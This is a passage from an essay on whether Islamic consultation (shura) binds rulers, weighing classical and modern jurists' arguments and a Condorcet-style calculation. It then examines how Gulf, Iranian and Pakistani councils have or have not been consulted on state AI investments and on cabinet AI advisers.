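Al-Raysuni's main Qur'anic example is the Queen of Sheba, who told her nobles that she would never make a weighty decision without them present. An obvious objection is that she worshipped the sun at the time, and her habits are not law for Muslims. He answers with a principle from al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Andalusian legal theorist. When the Qur'an quotes something false, a rebuttal comes before or after it, so a quoted statement without one is sound. Nothing in the passage rebuts the queen. Muhammad al-Amin al-Shanqiti, a twentieth-century commentator, noted that God confirms another of her remarks, that kings who enter a country ruin it and humble its nobles. She also accepts Solomon's faith by the end of the story.

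Adnan al-Nahwi, a modern critic, dismissed the Queen of Sheba's consultation as a technique for "managing automatons or ruling the dead". Al-Raysuni replies that if her advisers had been yes-men, she would not have needed to promise them a part in her decisions. This reply is somewhat hasty, since rulers with obedient courts often like to consult them for show. But nothing in the Quranic passage suggests that the nobles feared her, and al-Nahwi's reading has no better support than al-Raysuni's.

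It is less clear what the queen promised. She spoke of the nobles being present, which Al-Raysuni reads first as their "knowledge and consent" and then as unanimous or majority agreement. But someone can be present at a decision without having a vote on it. The nobles replied by leaving the choice to her, and Al-Raysuni describes this as an authorisation from her council. Perhaps it was, and they could have refused. But the story fits just as well with a queen who always listened to her nobles and then made the final decision herself. Al-Shatibi's principle doesn't settle which reading is right, because it shows only that her practice was good, whichever it was.

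### Does the Qur'an distrust majorities?

Hasan Huwaydi, a modern opponent of majority rule, argues that the Qur'an is generally hostile to majorities. He cites verses saying that following most people on earth would lead the Prophet astray (6:116), that most people will not believe (12:103), that most of them detest the truth (23:70), and that few of God's servants are grateful (34:13). Huwaydi, who also blamed the majority for the defeat at Uhud, concludes that the best people are always a minority and asks what can be said for the majority.

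In a long book on the same theme, Ahmad Rahmani argues that throughout history the masses have been wrong and an enlightened minority right, and he ends by calling on people to hand leadership to the righteous few. Al-Raysuni asks what use it is to make this appeal to a majority that supposedly can't understand it. Another problem is that Rahmani describes his righteous minority as "the majority of the scholars" and those who live by their wisdom, so he too relies on counting opinions, though only within a group he has selected.

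Al-Raysuni replies that the verses criticising majorities are about polytheists, hypocrites and others who reject revelation, and that it makes no sense to apply them to a council of believers. He adds that the Qur'an criticises elites at least as often. The notables of Noah's people told him he was lost in error and sneered at his followers as the lowest among them, and the great men of Shu'ayb's people threatened to drive him out. If the verses about crowds disqualify majorities, then those about notables ought to disqualify rulers too. I can't find an answer to this in Huwaydi's argument as al-Raysuni presents it, but the reply only removes an objection to majority authority and doesn't establish that authority.

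Al-Raysuni supports his position by arguing that Muslim scholars have long treated the number of people behind a view or report as evidence for it. He cites the specialists who preferred reports with more narrators, and Ibn al-Qayyim, who wrote that a view held by all four of the first caliphs was certainly right and one held by most of them was probably right. Ibn al-Arabi told ordinary people to consult the most learned scholar of their time and country, and to rely on majority agreement to identify him. Ali told Ubaydah that he and Umar had agreed to free slave women who had borne their masters' children, but that he had since changed his mind. Ubaydah answered that the opinion of two reliable men was worth more to him than the opinion of one.

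Al-Raysuni also uses a report about two funerals. People praised the first dead man as his funeral passed and condemned the second. The Prophet said that the first must merit Paradise and the second Hell, and told the Companions, "You are God's witnesses on earth." Al-Raysuni argues that if the general testimony of believers is reliable about Paradise, it can hardly be unreliable about who should hold public office. Such testimony may be better evidence about candidates than about policy. Neighbours have watched a man live his life and may know a candidate in the same way, but they can't have seen how a proposed law works in practice.

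Treating the majority's view as stronger evidence also does not give the majority authority to decide. A judge who believes ten witnesses over two has not given the ten the power to pass sentence. Al-Raysuni still has to show that the ruler should be bound by what most of his advisers think, and none of these examples shows that.

Ibn Hazm was right that universal support can't make a falsehood true, and al-Raysuni is unfair to dismiss the remark as stubbornness and bad logic. He does better when he quotes al-Shatibi, who agreed that truth doesn't depend on what people say but added that we come to know it through people. A ruler who wants to follow the truth against his advisers has only his own opinion about what is true. Asad made the same point by asking who should decide, in each case, whether the majority or the minority is right. Anyone who answers that the ruler should decide has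 to explain why his opinion should prevail.

### A leader chosen for his merits

Shafi argues that Muslims must choose as their ruler the person they think best in knowledge, conduct, ability, piety and honesty. Once they have found such a man, he says, it would be unreasonable to put him under restrictions meant for the dishonest, and it would discourage him from serving. He gives the example of Umar, who sometimes preferred the opinion of the young Ibn Abbas to those of more senior Companions because Ibn Abbas had the better argument.

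Shafi rejects hereditary rule, says that government must run by consultation, and quotes with approval Ibn Atiyyah's view that a ruler who doesn't consult must lose his office. In Shafi's view, the ruler must ask for advice and listen to it, but may then choose whichever opinion has the better case. Shafi allows that agreement among the majority might reassure the ruler.

Asad answered this kind of argument by pointing out that Muslims are supposed to choose the members of the council for their wisdom and righteousness too, so careful selection is no reason to trust the ruler's judgement over theirs. Shafi's conditions also exclude rulers who inherited power, seized it or won it by promising jobs, and those are most of the rulers who might want to use his argument. And the people who choose a ruler can't know in advance whether he is honest, which is the usual reason for applying the same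 restrictions to everybody.

In a 2002 study of the mujtahid ruler in the journal of the Islamic University of Gaza, Isma'il al-Astal argues that shura exists to inform such a ruler, not to bind him. He relies more on the ruler's competence than on his virtue. Jasir al-Awda, whom Shaykh Ali quotes, replies that a prince might once have been right when all his advisers were wrong, because life was simple, but that modern life is too complicated for this and the danger of dictatorship too great. His worry is sensible, though complexity is also a reason to doubt the advisers.

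### Holding an opinion and making a law

Qahtan al-Duri also bases his view on the ruler's qualifications. He holds that a ruler must follow the majority unless he is a mujtahid, who may even pass, amend and annul laws wherever there is no explicit text. But a ruler who has authorised the council to decide a matter must, in al-Duri's view, follow its majority.

Al-Raysuni accepts the rule that probably lies behind this, that one mujtahid should not copy another, but says it applies to scholarly opinions. A scholar may hold the view his reasoning leads him to, defend it and issue it as legal advice, and other people are free to accept or reject it. But they must obey a law, because the ruler has the power to enforce it. A ruler who loses the vote loses only the ability to impose his opinion on everyone else. He can still believe and say that he was right, so he has not copied anyone.

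I think this is the best argument in al-Raysuni's chapter. It shows that being learned enough to form an opinion doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. It is a reply to both al-Astal and al-Duri, and it doesn't depend on a disputed report or on guesses about what the Prophet would have done at Uhud if he had felt free to stay in Medina.

The distinction between opinion and law doesn't show that a majority is entitled to impose its opinion. When a council votes six to three, six people impose their opinion on the other three and on everyone outside the room. They need authority to do that, which might come from an election or from the idea that the affair belongs to the community they represent. A council that the ruler picked himself has neither, and it is hard to see why its votes should outweigh his decision. Al-Raysuni can answer this objection because he favours electing most members.

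Al-Duri's view has difficulties. Someone has to certify that the ruler is a mujtahid, and if rulers can certify themselves, the rule restrains none of them. It also frees a mujtahid ruler on questions where no explicit text exists, and legal learning often helps least on those questions. An expert in inheritance law may know nothing about dams. The most useful provision may be that a ruler who has authorised the council to decide can't withdraw that promise when he dislikes the result, since he made it before he knew what the result would be.

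### Sorting the decisions

Other writers distinguish between kinds of decision rather than kinds of ruler. In *Fiqh al-shura wa'l-istishara* (1992), the Egyptian jurist Tawfiq al-Shawi separates shura from *istishara*, the seeking of advice. He treats the outcome of shura as binding but leaves someone who is seeking advice free to ignore it, as a minister can consult an engineer without promising to obey him. The distinction may also explain why the old stories support different conclusions, since some may be about a community deciding and others about a leader asking a friend. But it restrains a ruler only if everyone knows beforehand which kind of consultation is taking place, because otherwise he can wait for the result and then claim he was only seeking advice.

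Asad proposed that the council's laws and its decisions on major policy should bind the ruler, while the daily work of carrying them out would be his. Most votes would need a simple majority, with perhaps two-thirds for going to war, amending the constitution or removing the government. If the ruler could not in good conscience accept a decision, he could not override it, but he could take it to a tribunal of jurists, who would rule on which side was closer to the Qur'an and the Sunna. The jurists would serve for life and could hold no other state post afterwards. The scheme is workable, and it allows for the possibility that a council might be badly wrong. But al-Raysuni's objection to Ibn Taymiyyah also applies here, because where the texts don't clearly favour one side, the tribunal's members will have only their own views on policy to guide them.

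A passage in *The System of Mushawarat in Jama'at-e-Ahmadiyya* forbids the Ahmadi community's leader to settle any important matter without consultation, but lets him overrule the majority in exceptional cases if he thinks it necessary. Since he judges which cases are exceptional, this is the advisory view with a strong expectation that he will usually follow the majority. That expectation could matter a good deal in practice if people demanded reasons each time he departed from it.

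Modern Shia jurists have their own version of the dispute, over the legitimacy of rulers and laws as well as advice. The online encyclopedia Feqhemoaser divides them into those who reject majority rule, those who accept it and those who accept it on conditions. According to WikiShia, Kazim al-Ha'iri and Husayn Ali Montazeri accept a majority vote in political matters that the sacred law leaves open. Fazlallah Nuri and Muhammad Taqi Misbah Yazdi reject it because they hold that legitimacy comes only from God. Their camp, like Huwaydi, cites verses that reproach the majority.

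### Are nine advisers wiser than one ruler?

Al-Raysuni says that the majority is most likely to be right, that exceptions are rare, and that rules should follow the usual case. He cites authorities for this but no evidence. The Condorcet jury theorem shows what would have to be true for him to be right. None of the writers on shura discussed here uses it, so what follows is only an illustration.

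The theorem is about a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance falls further as the group grows.

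With nine advisers, a correct majority needs at least five correct votes. Its probability is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of C(9,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1−*p*)^(9−*k*), where *p* is the probability that each adviser is right and C(9,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* advisers out of nine. If each adviser is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, which is better than a ruler who is right 70% of the time but worse than one who is right 80% of the time. It would take seventeen such advisers to match the better ruler. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

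Shafi and al-Astal recommend that the ruler hear advice before deciding, whereas the comparison so far has been with a ruler who decides alone. Suppose the ruler hears the advice, knows how reliable he and his advisers are, and makes mistakes independently of them. If he is right 80% of the time, he should keep to his own view unless at least seven of the nine advisers oppose him. If he is right 70% of the time, he should give way if at least six do.

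| How often the ruler is right by himself | He decides alone | He obeys the majority of nine | He weighs their votes against his own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 60%, but he thinks it is 80% | 60% | 73% | 68% |

The first two rows support the advisory view. A capable ruler who listens properly does better than one who must obey, because he can use his own knowledge as well as his advisers'. The last row supports binding the ruler. This ruler's judgement is no better than any of his advisers', but he believes it is, so he overrides majorities he should have followed and does worse than if he had obeyed them. On accuracy alone, then, the dispute depends on whether rulers know how good their own judgement is. Power and flattery make that difficult, because a ruler who rarely hears that he was wrong has little chance to find out.

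The least realistic assumption is that the advisers judge independently. Suppose the nine advisers rely on the same briefing for a quarter of all questions and judge the rest independently. If the briefing is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 70% of the time instead of 73%. If they always rely on it, nine advisers are no more accurate than one.

Adding people may not help much either. Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in four. Each adviser is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, which still averages 60%. The majority in a council of nine is then right about 70% of the time. A council of thousands could not get above 75%, because larger councils are more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

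Al-Raysuni imagines a ruler consulting people who are mostly his equals and come from the same social class. This is a problem because such people tend to have the same education and hear the same news. Asad thought that contrasting opinions in an assembly would reduce the effect of any one person's bias, which is true if the biases differ. Debate can correct mistakes, but it can also spread them when everyone defers to the first confident speaker. A ruler who appoints advisers because he likes their views learns very little from their majority opinion, even if the law obliges him to follow it.

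The calculation also leaves out questions with three or more possible answers, on which there may be no majority, and questions on which people disagree about what they value. When the Supporters refused to buy off Ghatafan with a third of their dates, they were deciding what they valued, not estimating a fact.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Al-Raysuni complains that people treat finding the best opinion as the only purpose of consultation, and he counts at least ten purposes and benefits. This helps his case for binding consultation more than he seems to notice. If rulers had to obey the majority only because it is right more often, a brilliant ruler with a good record could claim to be exempt.

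His distinction between opinion and law is a reason of this other kind, and it would apply even to a ruler who was right 95% of the time. The people who must live under a rule have a claim to take part in making it. The ruler's good record doesn't cancel that claim, just as a father's good judgement about suitors doesn't give him the right to choose for an adult daughter. Someone who thinks authority comes only from God's law will not accept that the people have this claim, but must then show that God's law gives the authority to the ruler.

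Modern supporters of binding consultation most often argue that it prevents tyranny. Shaykh Ali adopts the binding view partly because it turns a ruler away from despotism and keeps him under the people's supervision. The jurist Fu'ad al-Nadi, whom al-Mahdi quotes approvingly in *Consultation in Islamic Law*, calls shura one of the most important safeguards against breaking or distorting the sacred texts, because it gives the community a right to share in running its affairs. A binding vote can provide this protection even when the voters are mediocre, since it only has to stop the worst decisions, not find the best ones. But independent courts, fixed terms or a council with a veto might also stop the worst decisions, without obliging the ruler to carry out every plan that five out of nine advisers prefer.

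The Egyptian thinker Khalid Muhammad Khalid, whom Shaykh Ali also quotes, said that shura is "binding, then binding, then binding", because otherwise it would be a formality that humiliated the people consulted. Like al-Jassas's point about advice that could have no effect, this argument is persuasive only against a ruler who has already made up his mind.

Ahmad Kutty, a Canadian scholar writing for IslamOnline, says that shura is the only way to reach consensus and establish transparency and accountability. He concludes that a leader who abandons the decision of shura for his own opinions has betrayed the community's trust. Most of his evidence is the command to consult, which doesn't settle whether the leader must follow the advice he receives. His appeal to accountability is more interesting because it suggests a middle position, in which the ruler has the last word but must publish the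 advice and give his reasons whenever he goes against it. His advisers and the public could then keep count of how often he had been right, which a ruler who overestimates himself most needs to know.

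## Do shura councils bind governments today, and have they had a say over AI?

Saudi Arabia and Iran both cite Qur'an 42:38 and 3:159 as grounds for their councils, yet the two councils have nearly opposite powers. Article 1 of the Saudi Shura Council Law, in the English text of Constitute's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)*, quotes 3:159 through the clause about taking a decision and trusting in God. The king has the final say on whatever the council proposes. Article 7 of Iran's constitution quotes only the command to consult from the same verse, and the president has to sign what the assembly passes. Each quotation fits the council's powers, but the verses clearly didn't determine which powers the drafters chose.

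A council's name also doesn't show whether its decisions bind the government. Pakistan's military ruler Zia ul-Haq appointed an advisory body in the early 1980s and called it the Majlis-e-Shoora. In 1985 he gave that name to the elected parliament, which still uses it and can vote a prime minister out of office.

### Who can block what

The table sets out the legal position in six states. Article numbers refer to the state's constitution unless the cell names another law.

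| State and body | Who chooses the members | Can it block a law or the budget? | Who decides when it and the government disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: Shura Council | The king appoints the speaker and 150 members (Shura Council Law, Art. 3) | Neither. The king issues both by royal decree (Basic Law, Arts 70, 76) | The king (Shura Council Law, Art. 17) |
| Qatar: Shura Council | The amir appoints all members, at least 45 (Art. 77, amended 2024) | Both, on paper (Arts 106, 107) | Two-thirds of the council can overrule the amir, who can suspend the law (Art. 106) or dissolve the council (Art. 104) |
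| Oman: Council of Oman | Voters elect one chamber, the Shura Council, and the sultan appoints the other (Royal Decree 7/2021) | It can amend bills but only discuss the budget (Royal Decrees 6/2021, 7/2021) | The sultan |
| United Arab Emirates: Federal National Council | Each emirate sets its own method (Art. 69). In practice, voters on official lists elect half and the rulers appoint half | It can delay a law but not stop it (Arts 89, 110) | The president, with the Supreme Council of the seven rulers (Art. 110) |
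| Iran: Islamic Consultative Assembly | Voters, from candidates whom the Guardian Council has approved (Arts 62, 99) | Both (Arts 52, 58) | The assembly prevails over the president (Art. 123), but the Guardian Council can reject its laws (Art. 94) and the Expediency Council settles that dispute (Art. 112) |
| Pakistan: Majlis-e-Shoora | Voters elect most of the lower house, and provincial assemblies elect most senators (Arts 51, 59) | Both, though only the lower house votes on the budget (Arts 73, 82) | Parliament. The president can return a bill once (Art. 75) |

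The Saudi procedure is close to a textbook case of advisory consultation. The council passes a resolution by majority and submits it to the king, who decides whether to refer it to the cabinet. If the cabinet agrees, the resolution takes effect once the king approves it. If the cabinet disagrees, the council reconsiders and sends a new resolution to the king, who decides. The council may therefore give its view twice, but it can't hold anything up by voting no.

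Article 18 of the same law comes closer to an enforceable duty to consult. The king issues laws, treaties, international agreements and concessions by decree "after being reviewed by the Shura Council". Al-Shafi'i, who thought consultation was only recommended, would not have required this. The article may not always be followed in practice. A writer in an undated Saudi Gazette commentary said that a number of laws and decisions had never gone through the council. Article 15 includes the general plan for economic and social development in its list of the council's tasks, but not the budget.

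In September 2026 the newspaper *al-Madina* carried the state news agency's tally of the council's past year: 46 ordinary sittings, 555 resolutions and a little over 96 hours of debate. That is about ten minutes of debate per resolution, though the council's committees met 376 times and presumably did most of the work. Among other things, the resolutions asked the commerce ministry to get shops to accept every approved means of electronic payment, and the religious affairs ministry to send more imams abroad in Ramadan. The number of resolutions doesn't show how many the king or the cabinet acted on.

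### Qatar's council after the referendum

Qatar's constitution, in force since 2005, gave its council much more power. The budget can't take effect without the council's approval. If the amir refuses to sign a bill, he must return it with reasons, and two-thirds of the council can then pass it over his objection. The constitution also provided for voters to elect thirty of the forty-five members, but the first such election took place only in 2021.

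It was also the last. In October 2024 the cabinet proposed amendments to end elections to the council, and the council, most of whose members had been elected, approved them unanimously. Citizens voted on the amendments in a referendum on 5 November. According to International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum ends Shura Council elections* (2024), turnout was 84% and 90.6% of valid votes were in favour.

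Qatar's Shura Council's *Shura Council Holds Weekly Meeting, Approves Draft Constitutional Amendments* (2024) lists the changes. The articles on bills and the budget are not among them, so the council can still overrule the amir, but he now appoints all its members. He can also dissolve the council more easily. The old text required him to give reasons and barred him from dissolving it twice for the same ones, while the new text requires only necessity and the public interest.

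The package that removed the elections also added shura to Article 1. The article used to describe the political system as democratic, and now reads "democratic based on shura, justice and the rule of law". A defender could correctly point out that classical law never required a ballot or any other set procedure for choosing those who loose and bind. The objection remains that a council whose members all owe their seats to one man is badly placed to restrain him.

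A new article, 75 bis, allows the amir to invite the Shura Council, the ruling family's council and "the people of authority and influence", or any of the three, to discuss important matters, but doesn't oblige him to invite anyone. The last phrase probably translates *ahl al-hall wa'l-'aqd*, those who loose and bind. If so, the drafters treated this group as separate from the Shura Council, whereas al-Raysuni identifies it with a mostly elected council.

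The referendum was a very wide consultation with a binding result. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens' right to political participation* (2024) still rejects it, on the grounds given in the title. Namik Kemal's argument that no generation may harm later ones also counts against the referendum, since later Qataris lost a vote they had no chance to defend. The government's reason was national unity. The 2021 election had stirred up tribal tension because some members of a large Bedouin tribe could not vote, as Reuters reported in an article excerpted in ConstitutionNet's *Qatar passes referendum to replace legislative elections with appointments* (2024). But Qatar could also have addressed that tension by letting them vote.

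### Delay, reasons and vetoes

In the Emirates, the government must submit federal bills to the Federal National Council (FNC), which may "pass them, amend or reject them", according to the constitutional text reproduced in *Powers of the National Assembly* (2015). If the FNC rejects a bill, the president or the rulers' Supreme Council may send it back. If the FNC rejects it again, the president can still issue the law once the Supreme Council ratifies it. The constitution also lets the government legislate while the FNC is out of session and notify it afterwards. The National's *FNC election gives the public a voice in future change* fairly describes the FNC as an advisory body without actual legislative powers.

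Article 92 of the Emirati constitution lets the council debate general subjects and make recommendations, unless the cabinet tells it that the debate would harm the country's highest interests. If the cabinet rejects a recommendation, it has to tell the council why. Oman adopted a similar rule in 2011, requiring its cabinet to explain which of the councils' budget recommendations it had not followed. This kind of rule comes close to the middle position between binding and advisory consultation, but it is weaker because the government has to give its reasons only to the council, not to the public.

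Iran's assembly can reject laws and budgets, so by law its consultation binds the president. It doesn't bind the clerical institutions above him. The Supreme Leader appoints the six jurists on the Guardian Council who judge whether a law complies with Islam, an arrangement that somewhat resembles the clerical check Na'ini accepted in 1909. Officials can also bypass the assembly. In November 2019, a council of the heads of the three branches of government raised the price of petrol. Members of the assembly tried to reverse the increase but gave up after the Leader endorsed it.

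Of the six cases, Pakistan's parliament, which is called a shura, most clearly binds the government. A president who dislikes a bill can ask parliament to reconsider it, but if both houses, sitting together, pass it again, it becomes law even without his signature. The government can issue temporary ordinances when parliament isn't sitting, and parliament can discuss but not vote on a few items of spending. A separate Council of Islamic Ideology advises on whether laws conform to Islam but can't block them.

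### Saudi Arabia's AI company

On 12 May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a company that builds data centres, develops AI models and sells AI services. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owned Humain, and the crown prince chaired both. That week Humain announced that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for the first phase of its data centres. It also announced that it and another chipmaker, AMD, planned to invest up to $10 billion in computing capacity over five years.

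None of this required a new law, because in 2014 the cabinet had authorised the fund to finance new companies without seeking cabinet approval each time. The fund's money comes from assets the state has transferred to it, borrowing and its own returns, so most of its spending doesn't pass through the annual budget. Even a Shura Council with a veto over the budget would have had no vote on Humain. The council did vote in 2025-26 on a memorandum between the justice ministry and Hungary's national office for the judiciary, but its right to review treaties and concessions probably doesn't cover the chip purchases, because they are contracts between companies.

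Council members who wanted to look into Humain would have to go through its chairman, the crown prince, who has also been prime minister since 2022. Under Article 24 of the Shura Council Law, the speaker must ask the prime minister for any government documents the council needs. Saudipedia's *Shura Council Law in Saudi Arabia* (2024) explains that the speaker must also ask him before an official can attend a sitting. The crown prince chairs the state's data and AI authority as well, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The law doesn't forbid the council to ask questions about AI, but the council has to rely on the person who made the decisions for answers.

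The council has passed resolutions about AI, mostly about how government agencies should use it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a list this association of parliaments updates monthly, records that in 2025 the council urged the national accreditation centre to develop AI tools and proposed using AI to analyse data on road risks. Okaz reported a later resolution asking the National Debt Management Centre to build an AI system to find financing opportunities. According to the same report, the council also discussed the state airline corporation's annual report, so in principle it can examine state-owned businesses too.

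In September 2024 the council also approved the basic regulations of a UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh for research on AI ethics. The cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports. If the regulations and the statute are the same document, the council gave its opinion almost two years before the cabinet acted. Public accounts don't make clear whether they are, or whether the council's opinion changed anything.

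As of 25 May 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's list contains no Saudi debate, vote or recommendation on Humain, its data centres or its chips. This doesn't prove that nobody consulted the council, because the list is incomplete and members may have discussed the company in a committee or in private. The crown prince may well have consulted ministers, bankers and engineers too, which would satisfy a jurist who thinks a leader should consult experts about specialised matters. But outsiders can't check a private consultation, and it gives no say to affected people who have no expertise.

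### Asking the public about a draft law

The Saudi government did consult the public on one AI law. The telecommunications regulator, CST, published a draft of the Global AI Hub Law for comment. The law would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's law. Riyadh Daily's *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law* (2025) reports that the consultation ran from 14 April to 14 May 2025 and was open to people and organisations from other countries. Allowing foreign participants made the consultation wider in that respect than any shura council.

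The crown prince launched Humain, a state company set up to build data centres, two days before the comment period closed. The launch didn't depend on the draft, which concerns data held for foreign users. The state invited comment on how to regulate that data in Saudi data centres, but there is no record of it asking the public whether to set up Humain.

The draft reserved the main powers for the cabinet. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, says the cabinet would choose the regulator. *A new framework for data embassies* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that the cabinet or its delegate could end any hub agreement to protect national security or sovereignty. The regulator was free to accept or reject the comments, so the consultation was advisory.

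The draft may not have been issued yet. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog and so not the best authority, described it in June 2026 as under review. If it goes forward, Article 18 requires the Shura Council to review it before the king issues it. AI in Arabia (2026), a trade site, also reported a consultation, closing on 3 May 2026, on a draft Responsible AI Policy for all sectors and developers. That policy could more directly affect how companies build AI systems, but the report includes no official confirmation.

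### The Emirates

Abu Dhabi, the wealthiest of the seven emirates, made the biggest Emirati decisions about AI, not the federal government. In January 2024 the country's president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council chaired by his brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Two months later the council announced MGX, a company that invests in AI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, and G42, an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

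In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 then agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres on that site, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Federal National Council had no vote on any of this. It examines federal bills and the federal budget, whereas Mubadala invests money belonging to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Even a council with every power that supporters of binding consultation want could still have no say in an important decision if another level of government makes it.

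The US government did have a veto. Nvidia can't lawfully ship its best chips to the Gulf without an American export licence, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of them each to G42 and Humain. Binding consultation would give a domestic council roughly the same power over these purchases, but the US presumably used its power with American interests in mind.

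The Federal National Council has discussed AI policy more generally. On 4 December 2024 it adopted recommendations after a debate attended by the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama. Aletihad's *FNC adopts recommendations on AI* (2024) reports that the council wanted the government to review its technology and data protection laws to account for AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union adds that it asked for support for start-ups and an open data platform shared by the public and private sectors. These requests are sensible, and they take the expansion of AI for granted. The Union lists no later Emirati debate, and none about chips or data centres, but as in the Saudi case, this doesn't prove that none took place.

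In June 2026 the government created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, headed by Al Olama. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*, it reports directly to the cabinet. The government has also set a target of using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors and operations within two years.

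### An AI system as an adviser to the cabinet

In June 2025 the Emirati prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and would also sit on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* lists its tasks as supporting decision-making and analysing decisions in real time. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, a trade newsletter article, describes the system as deployed across federal boards since January.

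In September 2026 the cabinet approved a more specific tool called the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each matter before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* doesn't explain how this tool relates to the system announced in 2025, or give an example of a recommendation that ministers accepted or turned down. There is good evidence that the government has adopted AI advisers, but these announcements contain no evidence that the advice has changed a decision.

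None of these announcements mentions shura, so the comparison here is an inference. An advisory member whose recommendations ministers may ignore fits the definition of advisory consultation. It is less clear that software can be an adviser in the jurists' sense. It might well have the knowledge al-Raysuni requires, but his other two conditions, integrity and experience, are harder to attribute to it. Software also can't stand in for the people a decision affects, who were Maududi's reason for consultation.

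The number 32 is not impressive by itself. The Dubai Media Office says the recommendations are drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". If they all rely on the same sources, and perhaps on the same underlying model, their agreement adds little, just as it would among nine human advisers who share a single briefing. Whoever approves the sources has much the same influence over the advice as a ruler who picks his own council. An AI adviser can't resign in protest or tell a newspaper that the cabinet ignored it, unless someone has given it the means.

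An AI adviser could have advantages over a courtier, however, because it has no career to protect and can keep a complete record of its advice. If the government published that record beside its decisions, this would be one answer to al-Raysuni's complaint that Muslim states never gave consultation a proper organisation.

At the same September meeting, the cabinet also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of AI agents and the AI Advisor. The stated aims were speed and continuity, "within a governed framework". This system probably matters more than the advice. Ministers still decide if they approve each decision and the software only prepares the text, but if they come to approve whatever it produces, its advice will be binding in practice without anyone having chosen to make it so.

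### Qatar debates AI governance

Qatar's appointed council has held the fullest recent debate of the three. On 27 April 2026 its members discussed biased algorithms, privacy, legal liability, jobs and dependence on foreign technology (Qatar's Shura Council, *Qatar Shura Council Debates AI Governance and Refers Draft Legislation to Committees*, 2026). They also worried that technology was moving faster than legislators could examine it. The council sent the matter to its committee on health, public services and the environment, which decided on 3 May to continue studying it at its next meeting (Qatar's Shura Council, *Health, Public Services and Environment Affairs Committee Discusses Regulation and Governance*, 2026).

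The debate came about four months after the state had committed itself to investing in AI. In December 2025 Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure. The council's account of its debate doesn't mention the company. Reuters noted at the time of the referendum that the council has no say in setting investment policy, so even its power over the budget may give it little influence over such investments.

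Outside the six states, Bahrain's appointed Shura Council went further and unanimously approved a 38-article bill on AI in April 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union listed the bill as under review in the elected chamber. An appointed council can evidently take the initiative on AI, at least on how people may use it.

### Classing the cases

None of these governments has described its AI decisions as binding or advisory shura, so the classifications below are inferences. A case counts as binding if the decision can't lawfully go ahead against the will of those consulted, and as advisory if it can. "No recorded consultation" means no public record cited here shows the government consulting a council or the public before the decision.

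| Case | Class |
|---|---|
| Pakistan's parliament | Binding |
| Iran's assembly | Binding on the president, but subject to the Guardian Council |
| Qatar's council | Binding on paper for laws and the budget, with members whom the amir appoints |
| The Saudi, Emirati and Omani councils | Advisory |
| Humain, its data centres and its chips | No recorded consultation |
| The Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Advisory, through public comment |
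| MGX, Stargate UAE and G42's chips | No recorded consultation |
| Emirati AI policy, December 2024 | Advisory |
| The Emirati cabinet's AI adviser | Advisory, with no published evidence of its influence |
| Qai and its joint venture | No recorded consultation |
| AI governance in Qatar, 2026 | Advisory so far, since the council has debated the subject but no bill has followed from the debate on record |

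## Does the duty to consult reach companies, and does anyone's advice bind AI developers?

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, but the jurists who wrote about shura were mainly thinking of caliphs, governors and judges. The duty to consult doesn't extend to a private company's chief executive if it comes from holding public office, but it may well if it comes from deciding a matter that other people share.

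### Shura outside government

Verse 42:38 supports the wider reading, since it describes how believers run their affairs and mentions no ruler. Commentators generally date the chapter to the Prophet's years in Mecca, when the Muslims had no state, so the verse's first hearers are very unlikely to have taken it as a rule about government alone.

Verse 2:233 applies consultation to a family decision, the weaning of a child. Al-Raysuni argues that nursing the child doesn't entitle the mother to decide alone, nor does being the breadwinner entitle the father to. He applies the same rule to a child's schooling, health, home and travel. By analogy, investors wouldn't get the sole say over an AI model by paying for it, nor would engineers by building it. But the parents decide together because they have equal rights over the child, and people outside a company don't obviously have rights over its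 products. The verse also doesn't require anyone to consult the infant, who has the most at stake.

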